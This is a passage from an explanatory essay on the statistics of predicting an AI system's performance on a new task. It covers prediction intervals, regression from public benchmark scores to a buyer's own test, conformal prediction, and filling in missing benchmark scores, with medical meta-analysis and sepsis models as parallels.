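where SE is the standard error of the average effect. If every trial is large, τ is close to *s* and SE is close to *s*/√*k*, which gives the formula for a new task. The 2009 version takes *t* with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, a choice that Mátrai and colleagues say has no convincing theoretical basis. For System A, it would widen the margin by about a point.

IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) argued in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that a doctor needs to know what a treatment might do in her own clinic, which the confidence interval for the average effect does not show. In one of their examples, which combines seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, steroids reduced symptoms by an average of 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.96). The prediction interval runs from a reduction of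 1.60 to an increase of 0.58 (τ² = 0.148, SE = 0.227, *t* = 2.45). They estimated a 14.7% chance that steroids would do nothing or make symptoms worse in a new setting.

IntHout and colleagues then examined 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had found a statistically significant average effect and some variation between trials. In 72.4% of them, the 95% prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20.3%, the interval included an effect as large as the average one but in the opposite direction.

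Of the 347 meta-analyses whose prediction interval included the possibility of no effect, 148 contained no trial with a result in the opposite direction, so these figures don't mean that most of the treatments fail somewhere. Some of the intervals were wide because there were too few trials to estimate τ precisely. Even so, a reader who saw only the confidence intervals would have been too sure of what to expect in a new hospital.

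*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the proportion of comparable studies in which the treatment would bring a relevant benefit or harm. The equivalent for System A is the chance that it will score below some minimum on a new task. If the buyer needs at least 60%, the estimated chance of falling short is about 19%, calculated on the logit scale.

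### The same model in different hospitals

Clinical prediction models are a closer parallel to AI systems, because researchers test them at several hospitals and each new hospital wants to know how well they will work there. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested one such model at four US health systems. The model comes from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

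| Health system | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.93 |

The data cover 227,091 hospital visits, so each value is known to within about 0.01, and no two of the intervals overlap. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, which could be expected to reduce some of the differences. Applying the new-task formula to the four values on the logit scale gives a 95% prediction interval of about 0.62 to 0.97 for a fifth health system. The interval is this wide partly because four results give only a rough estimate of the spread between health systems.

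*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of interval for a larger collection of 34 studies of AI models. The average AUROC was 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933 and a 95% prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983, about seven times as wide. A hospital that relied on the confidence interval would be almost certain of getting a good model, even though the prediction interval includes mediocre performance.

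The interval covers variation between models as well as between hospitals, because the studies tested different models. Several studies reused the same public patient records, so there were fewer than 34 independent groups of patients. The average may also be too high, because when a study reported several models, Lee and colleagues used either its main model or the best-performing clinically relevant one.

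### Estimating the spread from few tasks

The new-task interval depends heavily on *s*, and eight tasks give only a rough estimate of it. If the scores come from a bell curve, an *s* of 15.3 points is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 10 to 31 points. The multiplier *t* allows for this on average, but a single task can still change the interval a lot. If the tester had left out the scanned forms, the interval on the logit scale would have been 42% to 96% instead of 29% to 97%.

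Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested the usual method on 10,000 simulated meta-analyses for each of several set-ups. With equal-sized trials and a variance between trials ten times the sampling variance within a trial, coverage of the 95% prediction intervals was about 95% for five, seven or ten trials. When the two variances were equal, coverage fell to 89% with seven trials and 88% with ten.

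System A's test has enough questions per task for the tester to distinguish real differences between tasks from noise. The variance between tasks is about 27 times the sampling variance of one task's score. With only 20 questions per task, the ratio would be below 3, and real differences would be harder to distinguish from noise.

A method can have good coverage on average even when the coverage of its individual intervals varies widely. IntHout and colleagues describe a 95% prediction interval as the range in which the true effects of 95% of similar studies should lie. Mátrai and colleagues object that this holds only on average over many meta-analyses. In one of their simulations with five trials and large variation, the best method had a coverage close to 95%, but about 60% of its intervals contained more than 99% of the possible true effects, and a few contained only 20% to 60%. A single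 interval calculated from five tasks is therefore probably too wide, with a small risk that it is far too narrow.

Some researchers leave out the prediction interval for this reason. *Response to commentary on "pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia"* defends leaving it out of a meta-analysis of a cancer drug because, with few and very different studies, the interval could run from nearly 0% to 100%. It argues that such a range would confuse readers and that the confidence interval is more reliable. But the confidence interval is for the average, so it will mislead a reader who wants to know about the next group of patients. When the prediction interval covers almost everything, researchers should report that the data don't support a prediction for a new setting.

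Similar scores on a few tasks can also make the prediction interval too narrow. If the estimated spread between tasks is zero, the prediction interval is as narrow as the confidence interval, but the true spread is rarely zero. IntHout and colleagues examined 441 statistically significant meta-analyses whose estimated spread between studies was zero. When they assumed a low spread instead, 74.6% of the prediction intervals included the value for no effect.

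A tester can estimate the spread better by using data from outside the test. *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community* (Haris, Romer and colleagues, 2026) used a Bayesian analysis that starts from a range of plausible values for τ, based on earlier research. For an AI system, that range could come from other systems' scores on many tasks. If the tester knew that the true standard deviation was 15.3 points, the margin for a new task would fall from 38.3 points to 31.7. But the borrowed value has to suit the new system. Among 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that the intraclass correlation for software projects ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073, even leaving out the most extreme tenth.

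### Whether the target task belongs to the population

All these calculations assume that the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of the tasks could equally have been the untested one. Random selection would guarantee this, but testers rarely choose tasks at random. They use tasks that they have data for and whose answers are easy to mark.

Few benchmarks choose even their own questions at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because it forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance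 on similar problems with larger numbers.

Predictions for the first version of Epic's sepsis model were far off because the test sites were unlike the other sites where it was used. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports an average of 0.65 in outside studies, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70. Wong and colleagues suggest that part of the discrepancy came from how the developer defined sepsis and from the model's use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign. The outside researchers therefore judged the model by a different standard as well as testing it on different patients. A buyer of an AI system faces the same risk if its staff judge answers by a stricter standard than the benchmark's.

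The insurer has reason to doubt that household claims are exchangeable with the eight office tasks, because claim files contain photographs and scanned letters, and System A did worst on scanned forms. The interval from 29% to 97% was calculated without that knowledge and is probably centred too high. The insurer could narrow the population to tasks with scanned documents, but it would then have only one score and could not estimate the spread. Reweighting the results can correct for a different mix of the kinds of case tested, but not for a kind that the test left out.

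A company can make the assumption true if it chooses the tasks itself. It could list the 60 office tasks for which it might use System A, draw eight at random and test the system on those. The prediction interval would then apply to any other task drawn at random from the list. The interval would probably still be wide, and the company would do best to use it to decide whether System A is worth testing further.

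## Regression from benchmark scores to performance on a target task

The insurer may also know how other systems did on claims, and can use those results to estimate how public scores relate to claims scores. Suppose it has run twelve earlier systems on a test of several thousand old claims, enough that chance has little effect on the claims scores. The twelve averaged 70% on the public benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 55% on the claims test, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The correlation *r* between the two sets of scores is 0.5. System A scored 85% on the public benchmark, and the insurer has not yet run it on the claims test.

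### The line and its two intervals

Write *x* for a system's public score and *y* for its claims score. Linear regression assumes that

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *e*

where *a* and *b* are the same for every system and *e* is a system's own departure from the line. The standard method also assumes that these departures are independent draws from one bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

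Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the twelve points. This line passes through the point where both scores are average, and its slope is *r* times the ratio of the standard deviations, or 0.5 × 12/10 = 0.6. The predicted claims score for System A is therefore

*ŷ* = 55 + 0.6 × (85 − 70) = 64

Another twelve systems would have given a somewhat different line. With *n* systems, the average claims score has a variance of σ²/*n*. The slope is a weighted sum of the claims scores. Each system's weight is the distance of its public score from the average *x̄*, divided by *Sxx*, the sum of the squares of those distances. This gives the slope a variance of σ²/*Sxx*. For a system with public score *x₀*, the prediction multiplies any error in the slope by *x₀* − *x̄*. The weights add up to zero, so errors in the average and in the slope are uncorrelated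 and their variances add:

variance of *ŷ* = σ² × (1/*n* + (*x₀* − *x̄*)²/*Sxx*)

This is the uncertainty about the mean response, which here is the average claims score of all systems with public score *x₀*. A single new system also has its own departure *e* from that average, which adds another σ². The analyst doesn't know σ and estimates it from the residuals, the differences between the observed scores and the scores on the line. The estimate *s* is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by *n* − 2. The 95% intervals are

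- for the average of systems with public score *x₀*: *ŷ* ± *t* × *s* × √(1/*n* + (*x₀* − *x̄*)²/*Sxx*)
- for one new system: *ŷ* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x₀* − *x̄*)²/*Sxx*)

where *t* has *n* − 2 degrees of freedom.

### The prediction for System A

For the twelve systems, *Sxx* is 11 × 10² = 1,100. The squared residuals add up to (1 − *r*²) × 11 × 12² = 1,188, so *s* is 10.9 points, and *t* is 2.23.

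| What the interval is for | Sum under the root | Margin (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of systems scoring 85% | 0.288 | 13.0 | 51 to 77 |
| System A | 1.288 | 27.6 | 36 to 92 |

The interval from 51% to 77% could help someone who will use many systems with public scores around 85%. The insurer is buying one system, so it needs the interval from 36% to 92%. Testing more earlier systems would narrow this interval only slightly, because System A's departure from the line accounts for 78% of the variance (1 out of 1.288).

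If the insurer ignored the public benchmark and treated System A as just another system, the formula from the height example, with *t* for 11 degrees of freedom, would give 55% plus or minus 27.5 points. With the benchmark, the prediction is 64% plus or minus 27.6 points. The public score moves the centre of the interval by 9 points but does not narrow it. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the spread around the prediction by 13%, but estimating the slope from only twelve systems reduces precision, especially for a system as far from the average public score as System A. For a system with a public score of 70%, the margin would be 25.3 points.

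The public score can still affect the decision. If the insurer needs at least 60% on claims, the estimated chance that System A falls short is about 65% without the public score and about 38% with it.

### How strong the correlation has to be

The standard deviation of the claims scores around the line is roughly √(1 − *r*²) times their ordinary standard deviation. The square of the correlation, *R*², is the share of the variance in claims scores that the line accounts for. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, different correlations would give these margins:

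| *r* | *R*² | √(1 − *r*²) | Margin for System A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 31.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 30.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 27.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 22.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 19.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 13.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 4.5 |

The insurer would need a correlation of 0.9 to halve the margin it could get without the benchmark. With a correlation of 0.3, it would get a wider interval by using the benchmark than by ignoring it.

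Twelve systems also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from −0.10 to 0.83, so the public score may predict performance on claims fairly well or not at all.

Some published regressions have much higher correlations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability index. To predict METR's time horizon from the index, they fitted a line for the logarithm of the time horizon to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The *R*² was 0.85.

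Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median *R*² of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. For a few, including SWE-bench Verified, *R*² was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than giving every model the average. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues point out that very high correlations are much easier to get with so few models.

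### Old models and current ones

The models in such regressions often span several years of progress, while a buyer usually chooses among recent ones. On the line fitted by Ho and colleagues, each one-unit rise in the index multiplies the predicted time horizon by about 40. The index is 1.40 for Claude 2.0 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so their predicted time horizons differ a hundredfold. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so their predicted time horizons differ at most twofold. If the predictions were typically wrong by 50%, they could still easily distinguish GPT-5 from Claude 2.0, but they could not reliably rank the top ten.

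Statisticians call this range restriction. With *s*ₓ for the standard deviation of the predictor,

*R*² = *b*²*s*ₓ²/(*b*²*s*ₓ² + σ²)

If the slope and the spread around the line stay the same but the models differ less on the predictor, *R*² falls. Starting from 0.85, it would change like this:

| Spread of the predictor, compared with the full set | *R*² |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.85 |
| A half | 0.59 |
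| A quarter | 0.26 |
| A sixth | 0.14 |
| A tenth | 0.05 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, warns of this effect in its own data. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs that test the same kind of ability, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs that test different kinds. But some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

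Range restriction lowers *R*² but does not change σ, and the width of System A's interval depends mostly on σ. When a developer or tester reports a regression, a buyer should therefore ask for *s* in points on the target task and compare it with the differences between the candidate systems' predicted scores. An *s* of 3 points would be small if those scores ranged from 40% to 80%, but not if they were all between 70% and 74%. The buyer should also ask for *s* among recent systems alone, since the spread around the line may have changed over time.

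### Noise in the public scores

Random errors in the claims scores widen the spread around the line without biasing its slope. Random errors in the public scores also make the slope too shallow, because some of the systems with high public scores were merely lucky and do no better on claims than their true ability allows. On average, the slope shrinks by the factor

(variance of the error-free public scores)/(variance of the observed public scores)

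The errors in benchmark scores can be large. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They note that random variation in a model's answers can change a score by 1 to 3 points from run to run, and that using a different harness (the software that gives the model the questions and grades its answers) can change it by more than 5 points.

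Suppose the errors in the insurer's public scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Error then accounts for 25 of the observed variance of 100, so the factor is 0.75. The line for error-free scores would have a slope of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Range restriction makes this worse, because among systems whose observed public scores have a standard deviation of only 7 points, the same errors would make up about half of the variance.

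Whether the insurer should correct the slope depends on how the testers measured System A. If its score of 85% has the same kind of error as the other twelve scores, the insurer should use the observed slope of 0.6, because the 85% may also be too high by chance. If the testers averaged many runs on a standard harness and the 85% is nearly free of error, the insurer should use the steeper, corrected slope, which gives a prediction of 67%.

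A consistent bias has a different effect. If every developer reports scores that are 5 points too high, the regression line already accounts for the bias. If only System A's developer does so, the prediction is 3 points too high, and the interval does not account for this error.

### Public scores outside the earlier range

The newest systems often have higher public scores than any system in the data. Suppose the highest public score among the twelve was 86%, and a new System B scores 95%. The line predicts 70% on claims, with a margin of 31 points. The margin is wider than System A's because an error in the slope changes the prediction more when the public score is farther from the average. But the formula is still valid only if the line stays straight above 86%. The course notes *Prediction and Robustness* warn that the data give no evidence that a line stays straight outside the observed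 range, and advise against extrapolation where possible.

A relationship fitted to benchmark scores may not hold beyond the range of the systems used to fit it, because scores can't exceed 100%. Systems bunch together near the top of an easy benchmark but may still differ widely on harder work. Using logits, as in the interval for a new task, keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, but the analyst still has to assume a shape for the relationship where there are no systems to check it against.

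Ho and colleagues extrapolate much further, extending the trend in their index to October 2028, when it would reach about 4.4. They convert that into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and call the forecast naive. The best models in their data scored around 2.65, so both the trend and the conversion would have to hold far beyond the observed range.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, used a similar regression to predict the time horizons of named new systems from Anthropic's own version of the capability index. The *R*² was above 0.99, and the post predicted that METR would find an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The predicted 50% time horizon was 40.3 hours, but METR could not have checked that prediction because its longest problem would take a person only 30 hours.

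An *R*² that high is surprising given how uncertain METR's estimates are. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from under 3 hours to over 12. Estimates this uncertain can still lie close to a line if they share most of their error, which may happen when every system attempts the same problems. A new set of problems could then shift all the time horizons together, and the close fit doesn't rule this out.

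METR later reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up by the same consultant, explains that the prediction was for the version Anthropic launched in April, which may have been considerably more capable. By then Anthropic had also recalculated its index, apparently from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the prediction for the launched version had fallen to 4.6 hours. Both posts give single values without prediction intervals, so even if METR had tested the launched version, a reader could not have told whether a result of about 3 hours was an ordinary error or a sign that the relationship no longer held.

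### Systems from the same developer

The regression formulas assume that each system's deviation from the line is independent of the others'. This is doubtful if the twelve systems include several versions of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In one data set, every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

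Related models also share strengths and weaknesses that a general index leaves out. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the patterns that remained after removing general capability. The largest was a tendency to do well on agent tasks but badly on vision and hard mathematics, and the five models that showed it most strongly were all Claude models. This pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Ho and colleagues' results.

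Suppose the insurer's twelve systems come from four developers, three from each, and the residuals of systems from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the average claims score, the twelve systems provide about as much information as six independent ones. The ordinary formula, which assumes independent residuals, would understate the uncertainty about the regression line.

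The same correlation can also improve the prediction. If System A's developer made three of the twelve systems, and those three scored 8 points above the regression line on average, System A will probably be above it too. With a correlation of 0.5, the insurer should expect three quarters of that advantage, or 6 points, which raises the prediction from 64% to 70%. The spread around the prediction falls by about a fifth.

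In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 285 models from 170 families. Their statistical model predicts a language model's benchmark scores from its size, the amount of its training data and a set of abilities shared by its family. They withheld some of the larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and predicted their scores with the help of smaller models from the same families. Nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals contained the observed score.

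Cai and colleagues also found that most of the intervals' width came from the spread of scores their model predicts even when its parameters are known, and little from errors in estimating those parameters. As with System A, more data of the same kind would therefore narrow the intervals only slightly. Better predictors could narrow them more. In a comparison of simpler methods, adding a separate term for each family cut the average error from 14.2 points to 4.8.

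### Intervals from earlier prediction errors

According to Penn State's statistics course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, the regression interval for a new system also depends on the errors following a bell curve, much more strongly than the interval for an average does. The central limit theorem applies to errors averaged over many systems, but a new system has a single error that isn't averaged. If an occasional system fails badly on claims, for example because it cannot read scanned letters, scores may fall outside the interval more often than they should.

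Split conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using the sizes of earlier prediction errors directly. For a 95% interval, the insurer would take these steps:

1. Divide the earlier systems at random into a fitting group and a calibration group of *m* systems.
2. Fit the line, or any other prediction rule, to the fitting group only.
3. Predict the claims score of each calibration system, and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
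4. Sort the *m* errors from smallest to largest, and calculate *k* = 0.95 × (*m* + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Take the *k*-th smallest error, *q*. The interval for the new system is its predicted score plus or minus *q*.

The two groups have to be separate because a fitted line lies closer to the points used to fit it than to new ones, so errors from the fitting group would make the interval too narrow.

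The method works if the calibration systems and the new system are exchangeable. When the new system's unknown error is ranked with the *m* calibration errors, it is then equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places. If there are no ties, the chance that it is among the *k* smallest is therefore *k*/(*m* + 1). Since *k* is at least 0.95 × (*m* + 1), this chance is at least 95%. The argument does not assume that errors are normally distributed or that the relationship is linear, and it holds for any number of systems. A bad prediction rule widens the intervals but does not reduce their coverage.

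The interval is finite only if 0.95 × (*m* + 1) is no more than *m*, so the calibration group must have at least 19 systems. With 18 systems, the calculation in the fourth step gives 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. The interval is then infinite, or 0 to 100% for a score. With exactly 19 systems, *q* is the largest error.

| Coverage wanted | Fewest calibration systems |
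|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The insurer has only twelve systems. If it used six to fit the line and six for calibration, the highest coverage it could guarantee with a finite interval would be 6/7, or 86%. Suppose the six calibration errors were 2, 5, 7, 9, 13 and 18 points, and the line predicted 62% for System A. The 86% interval would be 62% plus or minus 18 points, or 44% to 80%. The regression formula can give a 95% interval from the same twelve systems only because it uses the bell curve to estimate how large the rare errors are.

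The guarantee is also an average over many calibration groups and new systems. With 19 calibration systems, about one group in ten would produce an interval with true coverage below 89%. Because the interval has the same width for every system, it could cover too few of the systems with high public scores and too many of the others, even if its average coverage is correct.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid the shortage of systems by predicting individual missing scores, and they attach conformal 90% intervals to their predictions. Their table offers far more scores than models to calibrate on. But scores of the same model are related, and testers have filled in popular models and popular benchmarks more often than others. Good coverage for scores held out from such a table would not guarantee the same coverage for a completely new model, or for a private test of claims. (Conformal methods for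 cases where the new data differ from the old need further assumptions.)

### Whether System A is like the earlier systems

Both kinds of interval are calculated as if System A had been drawn at random from the same source as the earlier systems. But a particular company built System A, probably later than the other twelve and with different methods. One might therefore object that the errors for those twelve systems give no probability for this one.

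System A also belongs to many groups, and its predicted score depends on which one the insurer uses. The prediction is 55% based on all the systems the insurer has tested, 64% based on those with a public score of 85%, and 70% based on those that also come from System A's developer. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Using the group most similar to System A is difficult because the most similar groups have the fewest members. The insurer has tested only three earlier systems from the same developer, and perhaps none with the same tools.

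A frequentist, who understands probabilities as long-run frequencies, would reply that the 95% is the share of many new systems whose results the method's intervals would contain, if the assumptions hold, rather than a probability for System A. The assumptions are also weaker than the objection suggests. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the theorem behind the regression interval requires the new case's error to be an independent draw from the same bell curve as the old errors. It doesn't require the new case to be typical, so the interval isn't wrong just because System A has an unusually high public score or because the insurer picked it for that reason.

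The prediction assumes that the insurer did not pick System A for a reason related to the prediction error. If the developer trained System A on questions much like those in the public benchmark, its claims score will probably fall below the regression line. If the insurer chose it after an impressive demonstration on claims, its score will more likely fall above the line. The insurer can partly check the assumption by predicting the claims score of each later system in its data from the systems released before it, then counting how often the interval contained the actual score. With twelve systems, however, this check would reveal only large failures.

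A Bayesian would reply that a probability expresses what the analyst knows. If the insurer knows nothing that distinguishes System A's likely error from the others, it should treat the errors as exchangeable. If it knows something relevant, such as the developer's record, it should include that in the statistical model. Cai and colleagues treat model families similarly. They describe their families as a working grouping rather than a random sample of all possible families, and treat the differences between them as random to represent variation. The resulting uncertainty estimates are correct only if their statistical model is correct.

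In the simplest case, the two replies lead to the same numbers. If a Bayesian analyst starts with the usual flat assumptions about the line and its spread, the 95% interval for System A is again 36% to 92%. But the Bayesian can say that System A's score has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the model and the starting assumptions. More specific starting assumptions could narrow the interval, but it would then depend on judgements that another analyst might not share.

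The Bayesian reply is more useful for a single purchase, because it lets the insurer include what it knows about System A. But if System A uses a method that none of the twelve used, the insurer still has to guess how much wider the interval should be.

The insurer can avoid most of the difficulty by testing System A on claims, because it can choose the claims at random even though it can't choose the system that way. If System A's accuracy is around 64%, a random sample of 12 claims gives a 95% margin of about 27 points, as narrow as the margin from the regression on twelve other systems. The regression is therefore most useful before the insurer has access to a system, or when it has to decide which of many systems to test.

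## How accurately known benchmark scores predict missing ones

The insurer's regression used one public score per system, but developers and testers publish dozens of scores for a popular model. Researchers can use all of these together to estimate the model's missing score on another benchmark. They can check such estimates by hiding scores they already know and comparing the estimates with them.

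Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, which uses the known scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks to estimate the missing ones. The table was collected in May 2026, and only 23.3% of its cells contain a score. It includes only one setting of each model and one version of each benchmark, because near-duplicates would have made the missing scores too easy to predict.

### Filling in the table

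BenchPress uses matrix completion, a technique also used to recommend films from a table of viewers' ratings. It has four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits.
2. Rescale each benchmark's column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find numbers for every model and benchmark that make the formula below fit the known scores as closely as possible.
4. Use the formula to fill the empty cells, and convert the results back to ordinary scores.

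The formula for a rescaled score *z* is

*z* = *a* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

where *a* is the average of the model's known rescaled scores, *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ belong to the benchmark. The products allow a model to do better on some benchmarks than its average suggests, and worse on others. BenchPress starts from random values. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it fits the models' numbers by least squares, then does the reverse, and repeats this many times. A penalty on large values stops it from fitting noise when a model has few known scores.

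Suppose System A's known scores are on average 0.8 standard deviations above other models' scores, and the two products for one benchmark are 0.3 and −0.1. Its predicted *z* is then 1.0. If the logits on that benchmark have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the predicted logit is 1.3, which corresponds to a score of 79%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because adding more made predictions of hidden scores worse. Two factors also accounted for more than 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no empty cells. This second piece of evidence is weaker because those parts were small. One had 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six models, so a third factor would have been hard to detect.

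The stronger factor in the completed table is general capability. Models such as GPT-5.5 rank at the top on this factor and very small models at the bottom, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The weaker factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks from those for agentic search and competition mathematics.

### Errors on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores, showing it the scores of the five most similar models.

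| Prediction method | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | About 10 |
| The benchmark's average, adjusted for the model's general strength | About 8 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without names of models and benchmarks | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with names | 3.5 |

GPT-5.5 may have done better with the names because it had memorized some of the published scores. Without the names, it was about as accurate as BenchPress but cost much more to run.

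The result held up on newer data. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On scores from HELM, a public leaderboard, it was 2.9 points, but a typical score there was only 4.1 points from its benchmark's median. An error in points therefore has to be compared with how much the scores vary.

BenchPress put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, compared with 84% for all pairs. It was less reliable at identifying the best models. On a typical benchmark, 72% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight benchmarks for agents, predicted rankings stayed accurate under all the test protocols, while predicted scores became much less accurate under some of them.

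### New releases

A buyer is more likely to need predictions for a new model than for one already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this case with 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's remaining scores using only the scores of models released earlier and one, five or ten of its own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

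The last figure is too optimistic, because revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 known scores. With ten of them revealed, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones, which explains its reported error of 0.5 points. The distortion is much smaller for the three models with more than 60 known scores:

| Scores revealed | Median of all 27 models (points) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
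|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

A buyer with ten scores for a new model should therefore expect a typical error of 4 to 6 points. Most of the reduction in error comes from the first five scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. They selected GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.9 points. That figure also includes the five known scores as perfect predictions, and they chose the benchmarks using the same table they used to measure the error. They recommend repeating the search whenever the table changes.

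### What makes a score hard to predict

Errors varied about fortyfold from one model to another. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared easy and hard cases and removed parts of the table to see whether the predictions got worse. A benchmark was harder to predict if

- models' scores on it varied widely
- few models had a score on it
- no other benchmark correlated closely with it.

A model's missing scores were harder to predict if it had few known scores, scored low, or was not a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering). Predictions were also worse when the table had no similar model, or only much older models to learn from. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion, that predictions are reliable only for models that perform like those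 used to fit the method. This is a serious limitation for a buyer, because a prediction would be most informative for an unusual new system.

Removing all the other models from the same developer made no clear difference. In the insurer's regression, the developer's record changed the prediction by 6 points, but the insurer had only one public score for System A. When many of a model's scores are known, they probably already reflect most of the strengths it shares with the developer's other models.

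Removing all benchmarks of the same category made no clear difference either, so a benchmark on another subject can be just as useful as one on the same subject. But some of the correlations behind this are doubtful. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a benchmark for search agents, based on only five models. With five models, even unrelated scores have a correlation stronger than 0.88 about 5% of the time, and each benchmark can be paired with over a hundred others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the 0.99 to the choice of models, all of them strong, and warn against drawing further conclusions from it.

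The insurer's claims test has several of the features that make prediction hard. Only twelve systems have taken it, their scores vary widely, and there may be no public benchmark like it.

### From a median error to an interval

A median error of 4.6 points means that half of the errors are larger, but not how much larger. BenchPress therefore estimates a separate risk for each prediction. A small neural network, trained on earlier errors, estimates this risk from how far 15 prediction methods or settings disagree about the missing score and how much data in the table supports the prediction, such as the number of known scores and the closest correlations.

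The network distinguishes good predictions from bad ones fairly well. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions it rated safest, 2.5 points for the safest 40%, and 3.1 points for the safest 60%.

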